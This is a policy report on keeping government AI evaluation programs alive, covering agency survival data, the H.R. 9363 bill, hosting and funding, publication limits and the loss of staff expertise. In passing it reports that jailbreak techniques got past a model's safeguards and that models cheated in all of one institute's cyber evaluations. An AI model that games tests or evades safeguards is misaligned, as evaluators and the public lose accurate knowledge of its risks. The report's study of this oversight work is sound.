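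A program can have a legal basis without money, as the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) has had since 1995. No statute establishes the US center, but Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. House and Senate rules discourage appropriations without prior authorization, but the two chambers often waive those rules. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2020) quotes GAO's view that an enacted appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization". According to the Congressional Budget Office, Congress provided $494 billion in 2026 for activities under 512 expired authorizations.

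A manager who can win either a statute or an appropriation, but not both, should therefore ask for the appropriation, because it pays the staff. A statute still helps because it creates legal duties, which continue even when Congress gives the agency too little money to carry them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authorization of Appropriations* (2016). The agency's supporters can then keep asking why the work has stopped. Even with both, an agency can stay open but lose the people who can do its research. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality had a statute and an appropriation in 2025 and still lost about two-thirds of its staff.

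### How long agencies last

Political scientists used to think government agencies almost never ended. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the US agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only about 15% of the 1923 agencies had ended, or roughly 0.3% a year. But Kaufman's method missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973.

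*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) avoided this problem by following 426 agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. The government's official manual lists closed agencies, so Lewis could record whether each agency survived each year. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended, which is 59%, though Lewis reports 62%. The data cover 6,550 years of agency life in total, so the average risk of ending was about 3.8% a year.

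Small yearly risks add up. If 5% of the remaining programs end each year, about 60% are left after ten years (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times). At 2% a year, about 82% are left.

| Yearly risk of ending | Survive 4 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 3.8% (the average in Lewis's data) | 86% | 68% | 46% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 8.4% | 70% | 42% | 17% |

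An agency's risk of ending changes from year to year, and Lewis tried to explain why by comparing each agency that ended with others that had survived to the same age. An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president at its founding. If one party controlled both the White House and Congress when an agency was founded, the risk more than tripled once the other party controlled both.

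Lewis also found that agencies founded by statute were about half as likely to end as those founded by executive action. Suppose a program without a statute has a 5% yearly risk of ending under a friendly president. An unfriendly president would raise that to about 8.4%. A statute would cut these risks to 2.5% and 4.2%. On these averages, a statute slightly more than makes up for an unfriendly president.

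Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed most of the same data. They left out temporary agencies and some others, and found that 227 of the remaining 398 (57%) had ended. They also separated presidential orders from departmental ones, and their estimates imply that an agency founded by statute was about a third as likely to end in a given year as one founded by presidential order, and about half as likely as one founded by a department, as the US center was.

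In the same analysis, the risk to an agency rose after its founding and later fell. Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at about five years in one part of the paper and 12 in another, so its timing is uncertain. They argue that politicians need time to find out whether an agency is effective and loyal, and learn mostly from rare, public failures. The US center will turn five in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election.

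These figures can't predict whether an AI program will survive. Both studies excluded research institutions, and their data end in 1997. The studies can also count an agency as ended when some of its work continues elsewhere. By that standard, the Bureau of Mines ended, even though its mine safety research moved to another agency. Congress probably writes statutes for agencies it already likes, so some of those agencies' advantage probably comes from that support rather than from the statute itself.

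Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined 2,059 domestic programs that Congress enacted between 1971 and 2003. When the majority party that had enacted a program lost 10% of its seats, the program's chance of ending doubled, according to Good Authority's *The Policy Consequences of the 2010 Election*. A program that both parties voted for may be safer, which is a reason to accept a bill that takes longer to pass but has support from both.

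*The politics of agency death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied the British government's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others. Agencies that depended less on government budgets had some protection, but UK AISI depends heavily on public money and is often in the news.

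A statute would probably protect UK AISI less than it would the US center, because a British government with a majority in Parliament can change the law fairly easily. According to research cited in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004), politicians in such systems protect a policy by spreading its benefits widely and organizing the people who use it. Organized users can help in the United States too. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate. Three closed, including OTA. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to a strong network of supporters.

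### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363), a 2026 House bill, would give the US center a basis in statute. It would keep the center at NIST but rename it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (both CAISI). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill, with five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026, a week after its introduction.

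As introduced, the bill would give the center's director these main duties:

- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and test advanced American and foreign systems for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- Evaluate and improve defenses against attacks such as data leaks, tampering with models and jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards).
- Help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards for testing, security and reliability, including for robustness and interpretability.
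- Compare the progress of AI in the United States with its progress in adversary countries.

The director could also take any other action needed to measure AI risks or keep the United States ahead in AI research and evaluation. This would let a director start safety research that the list does not mention, though a later director could use the same discretion to drop it. The center would have no power to make or enforce regulations, so companies could refuse to take part.

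In committee, Democrats added interpretability research, standards for AI agents, and the tracking of AI systems that do AI research on their own, all by voice vote. The last of these comes closest to loss of control, which is missing from the center's current tasks. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* presented the bill as a way to protect critical infrastructure and keep American leadership in AI while China invests heavily. Evidently, safety researchers' questions could be added to a security bill without losing it any votes.

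The committee had approved a similar bill under a different frame in September 2024, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which the Center for AI Policy endorsed in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024). The 2024 bill's purpose was American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. The 2026 bill leaves those words out of its purpose, but its main section is still headed "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", so the drafters probably reused the older text.

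#### Money and the sunset

The bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" for the center's many duties and offered an amendment for $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center would need, and also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on expert hires. Babin supported more than $20 million but did not want the figure to endanger the bill. Accepting the lower figure to protect the bill was probably sensible, since an authorized amount is only guidance. Congress could appropriate less, or waive its rules and appropriate more.

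The whole section would expire five years after becoming law, even though it authorizes money for six fiscal years. Programs often continue after an authorization of appropriations runs out, but this sunset would also remove the law that establishes the center. If Congress kept funding the center, the Commerce Department could probably keep it open by executive decision, as it does now. A renewal vote would also give opponents a chance to remove duties they dislike.

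#### What the statute would leave exposed

Lewis lists several ways Congress can insulate an agency from presidents, including fixed terms for its leaders, a required balance between parties, and exemption from White House budget review. H.R. 9363 contains none of these. The commerce secretary would appoint the director for no fixed term, so the center could again lose two directors in a year. Insulation from the president also would not protect the center from Congress, which closed OTA even though OTA's board had equal numbers from each party.

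The bill would let the secretary study whether to move the center to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency. The secretary would have to send any results to Congress within 30 days. A separate agency would have a more visible leader and its own budget, but Lewis found no clear evidence that agencies with their own line in the budget lasted longer. The center would also lose a host that has sometimes continued work that the center dropped, such as research on bias.

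#### Status and rival bills

As of mid-November 2026, AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the bill after the June committee vote. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Obernolte is also working on a broader draft with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call reported in June that the draft would establish the center in law, override many state AI laws, set provisions for the safety of the most advanced models, and monitor AI's effects on workers. Including the center in a large bill can help it get through Congress, but would also give everyone who objects to overriding state laws a reason to vote against the center. H.R. 9363 has fewer natural opponents, though congressional leaders may find it easier to ignore.

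The committee approved two other bills 29 to 0 that day. The CREATE AI Act would give academic researchers shared computing power and data. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would set up a voluntary NIST program and a national database for AI failures. If Congress passed both, some safety research could continue under separate laws even if the center closed.

### Where to house the program

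Each kind of host protects some parts of a program at the expense of others. The table below is a judgment based mainly on how the older agencies and the testing institutes fared.

| Host | What it tends to protect | What it tends to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Measurement research and voluntary cooperation with companies | Leaders, whom a minister can replace, and research that does not lead to a standard |
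| Intelligence agency | Secret findings, and funding that depends on a threat | Publication, foreign colleagues, and questions with no enemy involved |
| White House office | Quick access to the president and other agencies | Nearly everything when the president changes |
| University | Publication and open-ended questions | Grants, access to unreleased models, and the program's safety when officials attack the university |
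| Nonprofit | Freedom to choose questions, set salaries and combine funders | The program's budget if a donor leaves, and its access to government secrets |

A standards body is probably the best host for official evaluations. Its staff have a professional reason to care whether a test is accurate, and companies have less to fear from a tester that can't fine them. A manager should still expect pressure when a result costs someone money, as it did the maker of AD-X2. Research on misaligned models may also need protection inside the standards body, since such research can take years to produce anything that looks like a standard.

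An intelligence agency can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. A standards body might not be able to do that, and publishing the details could help an attacker. But other researchers need to see and repeat most alignment and interpretability experiments. If a program moved entirely into an intelligence agency, outsiders might never learn that it had stopped working on its original research questions.

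A White House office gives its staff quick access to the president, but that closeness makes it a poor place for research that takes longer than a presidential term. H.R. 9363 offers a better arrangement, in which the center's researchers would stay at NIST while its director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

Universities and nonprofits can continue research that a government has rejected. Neither is independent of politics, as Harvard researchers found when they lost grants in 2025. A university gives its professors secure jobs, but the engineers who build and run the tests often depend on grants. A nonprofit can offer those engineers longer contracts and can work for several governments at once. But it can't require developers to give it access to their models, and it would usually need a government partner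 for tests that involve secret information.

A program can divide its work among hosts so that the others keep working if one closes. For example, a standards body could run the official evaluations, a government laboratory could run the classified weapons tests, and a university could run the experiments on public models. But a 12-person program split equally among three hosts would have only four people at each. The Mythos 5 investigation also depended on alignment researchers working in the same institute as the cyber testers. A small program should probably keep its people together and have a second host ready to take over.

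### Who should pay

Yearly appropriations are the natural way to fund official evaluations, because a legislature can defend the evaluations as a public service, but the money often arrives late. The US fiscal year starts in October, yet in mid-January 2026 most agencies that depend on yearly appropriations were still running on a temporary funding law, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A manager who waits for the final figure before hiring may lose a third of the year.

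Multi-year grants make planning easier, especially if they end at different times. Suppose a program has three grants worth $2 million a year each, with one ending each year. If every funder stops renewing, the budget falls from $6 million to $4 million, then to $2 million, which gives the manager time to find new money. If all three grants end together, the budget falls straight to zero. Staggered end dates help only if funders honor existing grants, which NSF often did not in 2025. A grant that pays most of the money early is safer than one that promises the same total in yearly installments.

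Philanthropic money is most useful for research that governments won't support and for a reserve. A program that spends $3 million a year would need a $2.25 million reserve to pay its staff through a nine-month wait like the one in Spokane. A government office may not be legally able to hold private money for that purpose, so a university or nonprofit partner might have to.

Foreign partners answer to different voters, and UK AISI kept studying loss of control when the US center's official tasks left it out. H.R. 9363 would let the center share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries. The bill does not mention foreign funding, and a national testing center that accepted any would invite suspicion. A foreign partner is therefore more useful for preserving methods and experience than for paying salaries.

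#### Two funders who answer to the same politics

A second funder adds little safety if the same event would make both withdraw. Suppose a program has two funders, each with a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. The program can always replace one of them in time for the next year, but it closes if it loses both in the same year. If the funders decide independently, the chance of losing both in a given year is 1%, and the program has a 90% chance of lasting ten years.

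Now suppose both funders are agencies under the same president. Each year there is an 8% chance that a change in White House policy makes both withdraw, and each agency has a small separate risk that brings its total to 10%. The chance of losing both in a given year is now just over 8%, so the program has a 43% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 35% with a single funder. Each agency is as reliable as before, but the second now adds very little protection.

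DARPA and NSF both answer to the president, so an American program funded by both still depends on one administration. A state government, a British ministry or a foundation would be a better second source. Funders can also share risks unrelated to elections. Two foundations whose donors got rich from the same AI company could both cut their grants if its shares fell, perhaps just as the company cut its own safety research.

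A manager can check this by writing down, for each pair of funders, the single event most likely to make both leave. If the answer for every pair is the next presidential election, the program effectively has one funder.

### The case against protecting a program too well

Voters elect governments partly to change what the state pays for. Lewis warns that agencies insulated from presidential control outlast other agencies, so each new president inherits a government that is harder to direct. Researchers in many fields think their subject is too important for that objection to apply, and AI safety researchers may think the same about theirs.

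New priorities can also improve a program. In 2025, for example, ministers told the British and American institutes to test foreign models. An institute with a fixed list of questions and a guaranteed budget could have refused, and its government would have known less about systems its citizens were already using.

A protected program can also outlive its usefulness. *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, gives the example of a federal fund for presidential campaigns. The fund holds more than $400 million, but no candidate has used it since 2016. AI research may be especially prone to this, because a test designed for one generation of models can be useless for the next.

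An expired authorization is much weaker evidence that a program has outlived its use. Congress has kept funding some activities for more than ten years after their authorizations lapsed. In 2024, those activities received nearly two-thirds of the money for activities with expired authorizations, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024*.

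Governments are not necessarily good at choosing which programs to end, either. James and colleagues found that the agencies that replaced closed ones in Britain performed no better. A closure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of an agency's work, though ministers still have the right to make that decision.

A law could protect the decision process without guaranteeing the outcome. It could require a minister who redirects the research to announce the change, give reasons, and allow six months to transfer data and staff. H.R. 9363 would require yearly reports on the center's goals and how it measures progress, but no outside review before the sunset. An outside review in the fourth year would give Congress better evidence on whether to renew the center.

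The program can also decide in advance when to stop a line of research. For example, if a test no longer distinguishes safer models from more dangerous ones, the manager could give the team a year to fix it and, if they can't, move their positions to another research question.

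## Protecting publication and independence

A program can keep its host, staff and money but lose its freedom to publish. In June 2026 the US center was still testing models when officials reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports about them.

### The halt to public reports

The center's best-known reports were about Chinese models. It published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. In May 2026 it reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

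On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave three agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One is the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, whose director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order requires the agencies to consult the director of NIST, but it does not mention the US center or forbid it to publish.

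A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials acted amid concern that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, though some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing.

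Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, objected on June 26. In a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, he accepted that the NSA should have a role but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other American researchers, and that the center's DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd was using the administration's own competition frame to defend publication, although his wording made it easy for officials to refuse.

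In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask why officials had blocked the center's reports. Khanna also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. The White House had told the center in its AI Action Plan to study that subject and publish the results "as appropriate", but the center had reportedly left the subject out of its latest evaluations.

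### What the center kept publishing

The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists several reports and guides that came out after the reported halt.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | A 21-page report with scores, test descriptions and settings |
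| July 23 | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | A shorter report with UK AISI on cyber capabilities |
| September 17 | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | An assessment of cyber capabilities |
| November 24 | How to measure "uplift", the help that AI gives people with a task | Draft guidance, open for comment until February 22, 2027 |

All three models in the table are Chinese. NIST's list has no separate report on an American model since June, but the center had rarely published one before then either. The list includes one joint pre-release test with the British institute, from when both were still called safety institutes. The newer reports do include American models as comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores of 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks.

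The June instruction therefore either lapsed within weeks for Chinese models or never fully covered them. It may have mattered more for American models, by stopping a fuller public record when it had barely begun. The reports on Chinese models also became narrower. The GLM-5.2 report covered general abilities, security and safeguards but not censorship, and the next two concentrated on cyberattacks.

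### Did the security frame make secrecy easier?

The government has a serious reason to withhold some results. Suppose evaluators find that a model can break into a common hospital scheduling system in eight of ten attempts but always fails against a bank's software. If they published that result, criminals would learn which model to use and whom to attack, perhaps months before every hospital had installed a fix. Removing the technical details would help only a little, because the conclusion alone is useful to an attacker. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect.

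This argument is strongest for unfixed weaknesses and for the test questions. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, because attackers can test those on their own computers, and the center did keep publishing about them. It hardly applies to censorship, since a hacker gains nothing from learning that a Chinese model repeats its government's account of history. It also does not obviously justify hiding all the rules of the voluntary testing framework, which the White House finalized in August but had not released by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

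The security frame probably made the center's results easier to withhold. An official can justify suppressing a report on cyberattacks by saying it would help attackers, but would find it harder to justify suppressing a report on biased hiring software. The same frame had helped the center survive in 2025, so its managers could not easily have refused it.

However, a security frame does not by itself end publication. UK AISI has "security" in its name and still published an account of its own failed cyber test. Officials can also hold back a report without a security reason. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that the US center tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do. A program's freedom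 to publish may depend less on its frame than on who can delay a report and whether they have to give a reason.

The competition frame seems to have encouraged publication, since officials have an incentive to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese models. But a center that mostly reports on its country's rivals will find it harder to persuade foreign readers that its tests are fair.

### Reporting to the White House

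In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally. ABC News reported that critics feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

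Some evidence supports the second argument. In June the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center had apparently tested the model in question days before Anthropic took it offline, but the results had little influence on the decision. The people who mattered were those with access to the president. A powerful ally could also help the center when it asks for money, since about a third of its 2026 funding was a loan from a government technology fund rather than an appropriation.

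An institute can also be close to a leader and still publish. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute's findings still reach the public. But Leung's advisory role is public, so people can take it into account when they read the institute's work. The most worrying part of the American arrangement is its informality. If a White House official phones to ask for a softer conclusion, there may be no record of the request, and a later investigator would see only the softer conclusion.

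A manager who wants the benefits could ask for a written agreement that the center will brief the White House and the Commerce Department at the same time and log every change either requests. Officials would still hear about a dangerous model quickly, but the scientists who ran the tests would decide what the report concludes.

### The publication clauses of H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363, the U.S. House bill that would establish the center by statute, has three clauses that would affect what the public learns. This section describes them as they read when the bill was introduced.

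Under the first clause, the director "may" publish an evaluation when the director thinks it appropriate. This would let the director hold back details that could help an attacker. It would also give the decision to a named person at the center, which is somewhat better than an instruction from elsewhere in the government. But the director could lawfully publish nothing for five years, and a director without a fixed term may not want to defy the officials who can replace them. The bill is firmer about methods, requiring the director to publish the standards, guidelines and best practices that the center helps to develop, after consulting AI developers. Congress could strengthen the first clause by requiring the director to publish either a summary of each evaluation or a written reason for withholding it.

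Under the second clause, the center could not release information that a company had shared unless the company consented. The information would also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Companies would have less to fear from sharing an unreleased model or a record of its failures. But the bill does not settle whether the restriction also covers the center's own findings about what companies share. For example, the center might find that an unreleased model lent by a company can guide a beginner through a difficult step in making a toxin. The company did not supply that finding, but its lawyers could argue that it reveals something about a confidential product.

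The center does not need Z.ai's consent to report on a model it has downloaded. If American companies could veto reports and Chinese companies could not, the public record would show more weaknesses in Chinese models regardless of which country's models were safer. The center could reduce this imbalance by having each company agree in advance to the release of a summary that includes the scores and describes the tests.

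The third clause bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the shared information to regulate the company's related activities. A company would then have less reason to hide bad news from the center. But if it told the center that its agent had been leaking customers' medical records, a state regulator could not use that disclosure to act against the company. The regulator could presumably still act on evidence it gathered itself, though it might not know where to look. A company might even disclose a problem to the center early to try to make the information harder for regulators to use. A narrower clause could protect what companies volunteer while leaving regulators free to use the center's own test results.

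The bill would require a yearly report to Congress on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. Congress would therefore get some information even if the center published nothing, but the bill does not require anyone to make the report public.

### Methods, outside evaluators and foreign partners

Since June the center has had the most success publishing its methods while restricting the details. Its GLM-5.2 report describes a private set of 30 malicious cyber requests without printing them, and explains how the center ran and scored the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft guidance on uplift, so outsiders can criticize the method before NIST makes it final.

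The drawback is that outsiders can't fully check a result from a private test. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the center had written itself. The center had a good reason to keep the test private, since a developer can train a model on published questions, but this means Z.ai can't verify the score itself. It would help to use at least one public test for each major conclusion, as the center did for cyberattacks.

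A second evaluator outside government can keep the public informed if the official one stops publishing. Two companies published tests of GLM-5.3 within six weeks of the center's report. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, so their result is more convincing alongside others. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 complex cyberattacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

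Outside partners can also publish the tests themselves. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks from its partnership with the center. Scale is less independent than a group that has no agreement with the center, but other evaluators can now use the test. Outside evaluators would still need each company's permission to test unreleased American models.

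A single government may find it harder to silence foreign partners. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and six weeks after the reported halt. It found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The former official writing in Just Security wants joint assessments to become routine, partly because China would find them harder to dismiss as American protectionism.

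The Kimi K3 report was an easy case, since both governments had reasons to publish findings about a Chinese model. A joint report on an American model's weaknesses would be a better test of the idea. Some British findings about American models reach the public through the companies' own documents, but the companies choose what goes into them. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered, and none that the US center had.

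The foreign partner should run at least some tests itself, because if it only receives secret American results, it will probably have to keep them secret too. The shared testing practices of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science should help, since its members come from nine countries and the European Union, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. Partners that already test in similar ways can repeat each other's work without waiting for the original data.

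People outside government have also tried to force disclosure in court, with little success so far. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to see the White House's testing framework. The government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In early November, Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). A lawsuit can embarrass officials, but it is too slow to protect research on models that companies replace every few months.

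### Schedules, integrity rules and cleared reviewers

The center appears to have no public deadline for its reports. It could promise to publish within 45 days of a model's release. It would have met that deadline for Kimi K3 (7 days), GLM-5.2 (31 days) and GLM-5.3 (34 days). It would have missed it for DeepSeek-R1, even though it had tested that model within a week. If it had to withhold a report, it could publish a notice on the due date that states the model's name, what the test covered and which office made the decision. Officials could still keep a dangerous result secret, but they would have to make that decision by the deadline.

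Scientific integrity rules usually forbid officials from changing research findings for political reasons. These rules are worth having, especially if the White House becomes more involved, but they protect a report's content better than its release. In the AD-X2 affair, the Bureau of Standards kept its conclusion about the battery additive, but the Commerce Department stopped it from distributing the report. Public accounts of the 2026 halt also describe officials blocking reports, not rewriting them. An integrity policy should therefore require officials to object in writing within a set time, perhaps 30 days.

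Some results will have to stay classified, so someone with a security clearance should check them. Hickok points out that Executive Order 14409 gives no role to GAO and does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. GAO or a committee from the National Academy of Sciences could examine a sample of the tests each year. The reviewers could then tell the public whether the tests were sound, whether the agencies' summaries matched the results, and whether the agencies had withheld anything for reasons other than security. The reviewers should choose the sample themselves from a numbered log of every test, so that the agencies can't show them only the best work.

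A small program probably can't set up all these safeguards at once. The publication schedule takes the least effort, and a manager should try to agree on it before the first unwelcome result. Once officials know what a report contains, they will judge any proposed deadline by whether it helps or hurts them.

### Warning signs

Counting reports by subject is the easiest way to see gaps in the publication record. The US center's output in the second half of 2026 looked respectable, but it included no separate report on an American model and apparently nothing on censorship. An outside group could keep a table of models and subjects and ask about any cell that stays empty for a year.

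Unexplained edits are another sign. In May 2026 the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. That same month, the Commerce Department removed the web section describing the agreements and gave no reason, Transformer reported. The June order can't explain the removal because Trump had not yet signed it.

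Smaller discrepancies may be innocent. The Kimi K3 report is marked "Updated August 12" but doesn't say what changed. It gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on an attack-building test, while the center had reported 21.4% on the same test less than a week earlier. The evaluators may have used different settings. The GLM-5.2 report has July 8 on its cover but includes a share valuation from July 17, the day it was released (NIST, 2026). None of this suggests that anyone tampered with a finding. But if a program doesn't explain routine corrections, readers can't tell them from political ones. The program should add a dated line to each report saying what it changed, and outsiders should save a copy on the day of publication.

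The most serious warning sign is a conclusion released without its methods. The classified process makes this more likely, because the government could announce that a model is safe enough for release without revealing the threshold or the tests. A company could then advertise a result that its customers couldn't evaluate. A program that can't publish its method should at least disclose how many tests it ran, what kinds of harm they covered and whether anyone outside the agency checked the work.

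## Keeping expertise when staff leave

A published report can explain how an evaluation worked, but it rarely includes everything the evaluators knew. Some of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they picked it up by doing the work and can't fully write it down. After they leave, a program may still have its software, budget and agreements with companies but nobody who can get a reliable result.

### What evaluators know

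Getting a model to show its full ability takes skill. Suppose a new evaluator asks a model to break into a practice computer network 20 times, and it succeeds twice. An experienced colleague reads the logs and notices that the testing software kept cutting off the model's longer commands. She fixes the software, and the model succeeds 11 times. If the program had reported the first result, ministers would have thought the model was much less dangerous than it was.

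Models cheated in all of UK AISI's cyber capability evaluations, so a perfect score may only mean that a model found the answers rather than solved the tasks. An evaluator who has seen such cheating before knows which logs to check first.

Evaluators also know whom to call at each company. The right engineer may be able to confirm within an hour that the model under test is the version the company plans to release, while a message to the company's general address might go unanswered for a week.

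Some of this knowledge can be written down. The evaluator could have described the problem with long commands in a manual, and anyone can write down the engineer's phone number, although the engineer may not trust a stranger who calls. A manager should first find out what staff could write down but haven't, because that knowledge is the easiest to save.

### Evidence from nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the best-known study of tacit knowledge in government research, argues that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on knowledge that exists only in people. They contrast this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

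In The Independent, the two researchers gave an example from the Second World War. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing an atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", because a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft even if it had the old documents. Their evidence came from historical records and the recollections of weapons designers, who have an interest in seeming irreplaceable. Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads, is a useful check on their conclusion because government auditors examined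 the case.

#### How the United States relearned to make Fogbank

In the 1980s the United States made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, then stopped and dismantled the main plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. But NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

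NNSA recognized the danger and planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, staff would practice in a small pilot plant that had survived, and NNSA would consider developing a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late. Managers moved the pilot plant's money to other weapons after 2003 and restored some of it in 2004. They also dropped the substitute, partly because they were confident they could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead program, NNSA had itself warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

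In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute it had revived. It spent the other $24 million keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly so that the plant's technicians would not lose their skills.

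The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a Los Alamos journal, which explained that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records but produced Fogbank that was too pure. The old process had left an impurity that the warhead needed, so NNSA had to change the new process to put it back. It is unclear whether the original workers knew that the impurity mattered. If they didn't, interviewing them before they retired would not have helped, but keeping a small plant running might have.

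NNSA disputed part of this account in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). The agency denied having forgotten the recipe and said any new production line for such a complex material would have had problems, but it accepted that retirements had made the task harder. The Center itself argued that GAO had found bad management, not a lack of expertise.

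Both explanations are probably partly right. The departures created the risk, and managers then neglected the measures meant to contain it. The $69 million therefore overstates the cost of the lost knowledge alone.

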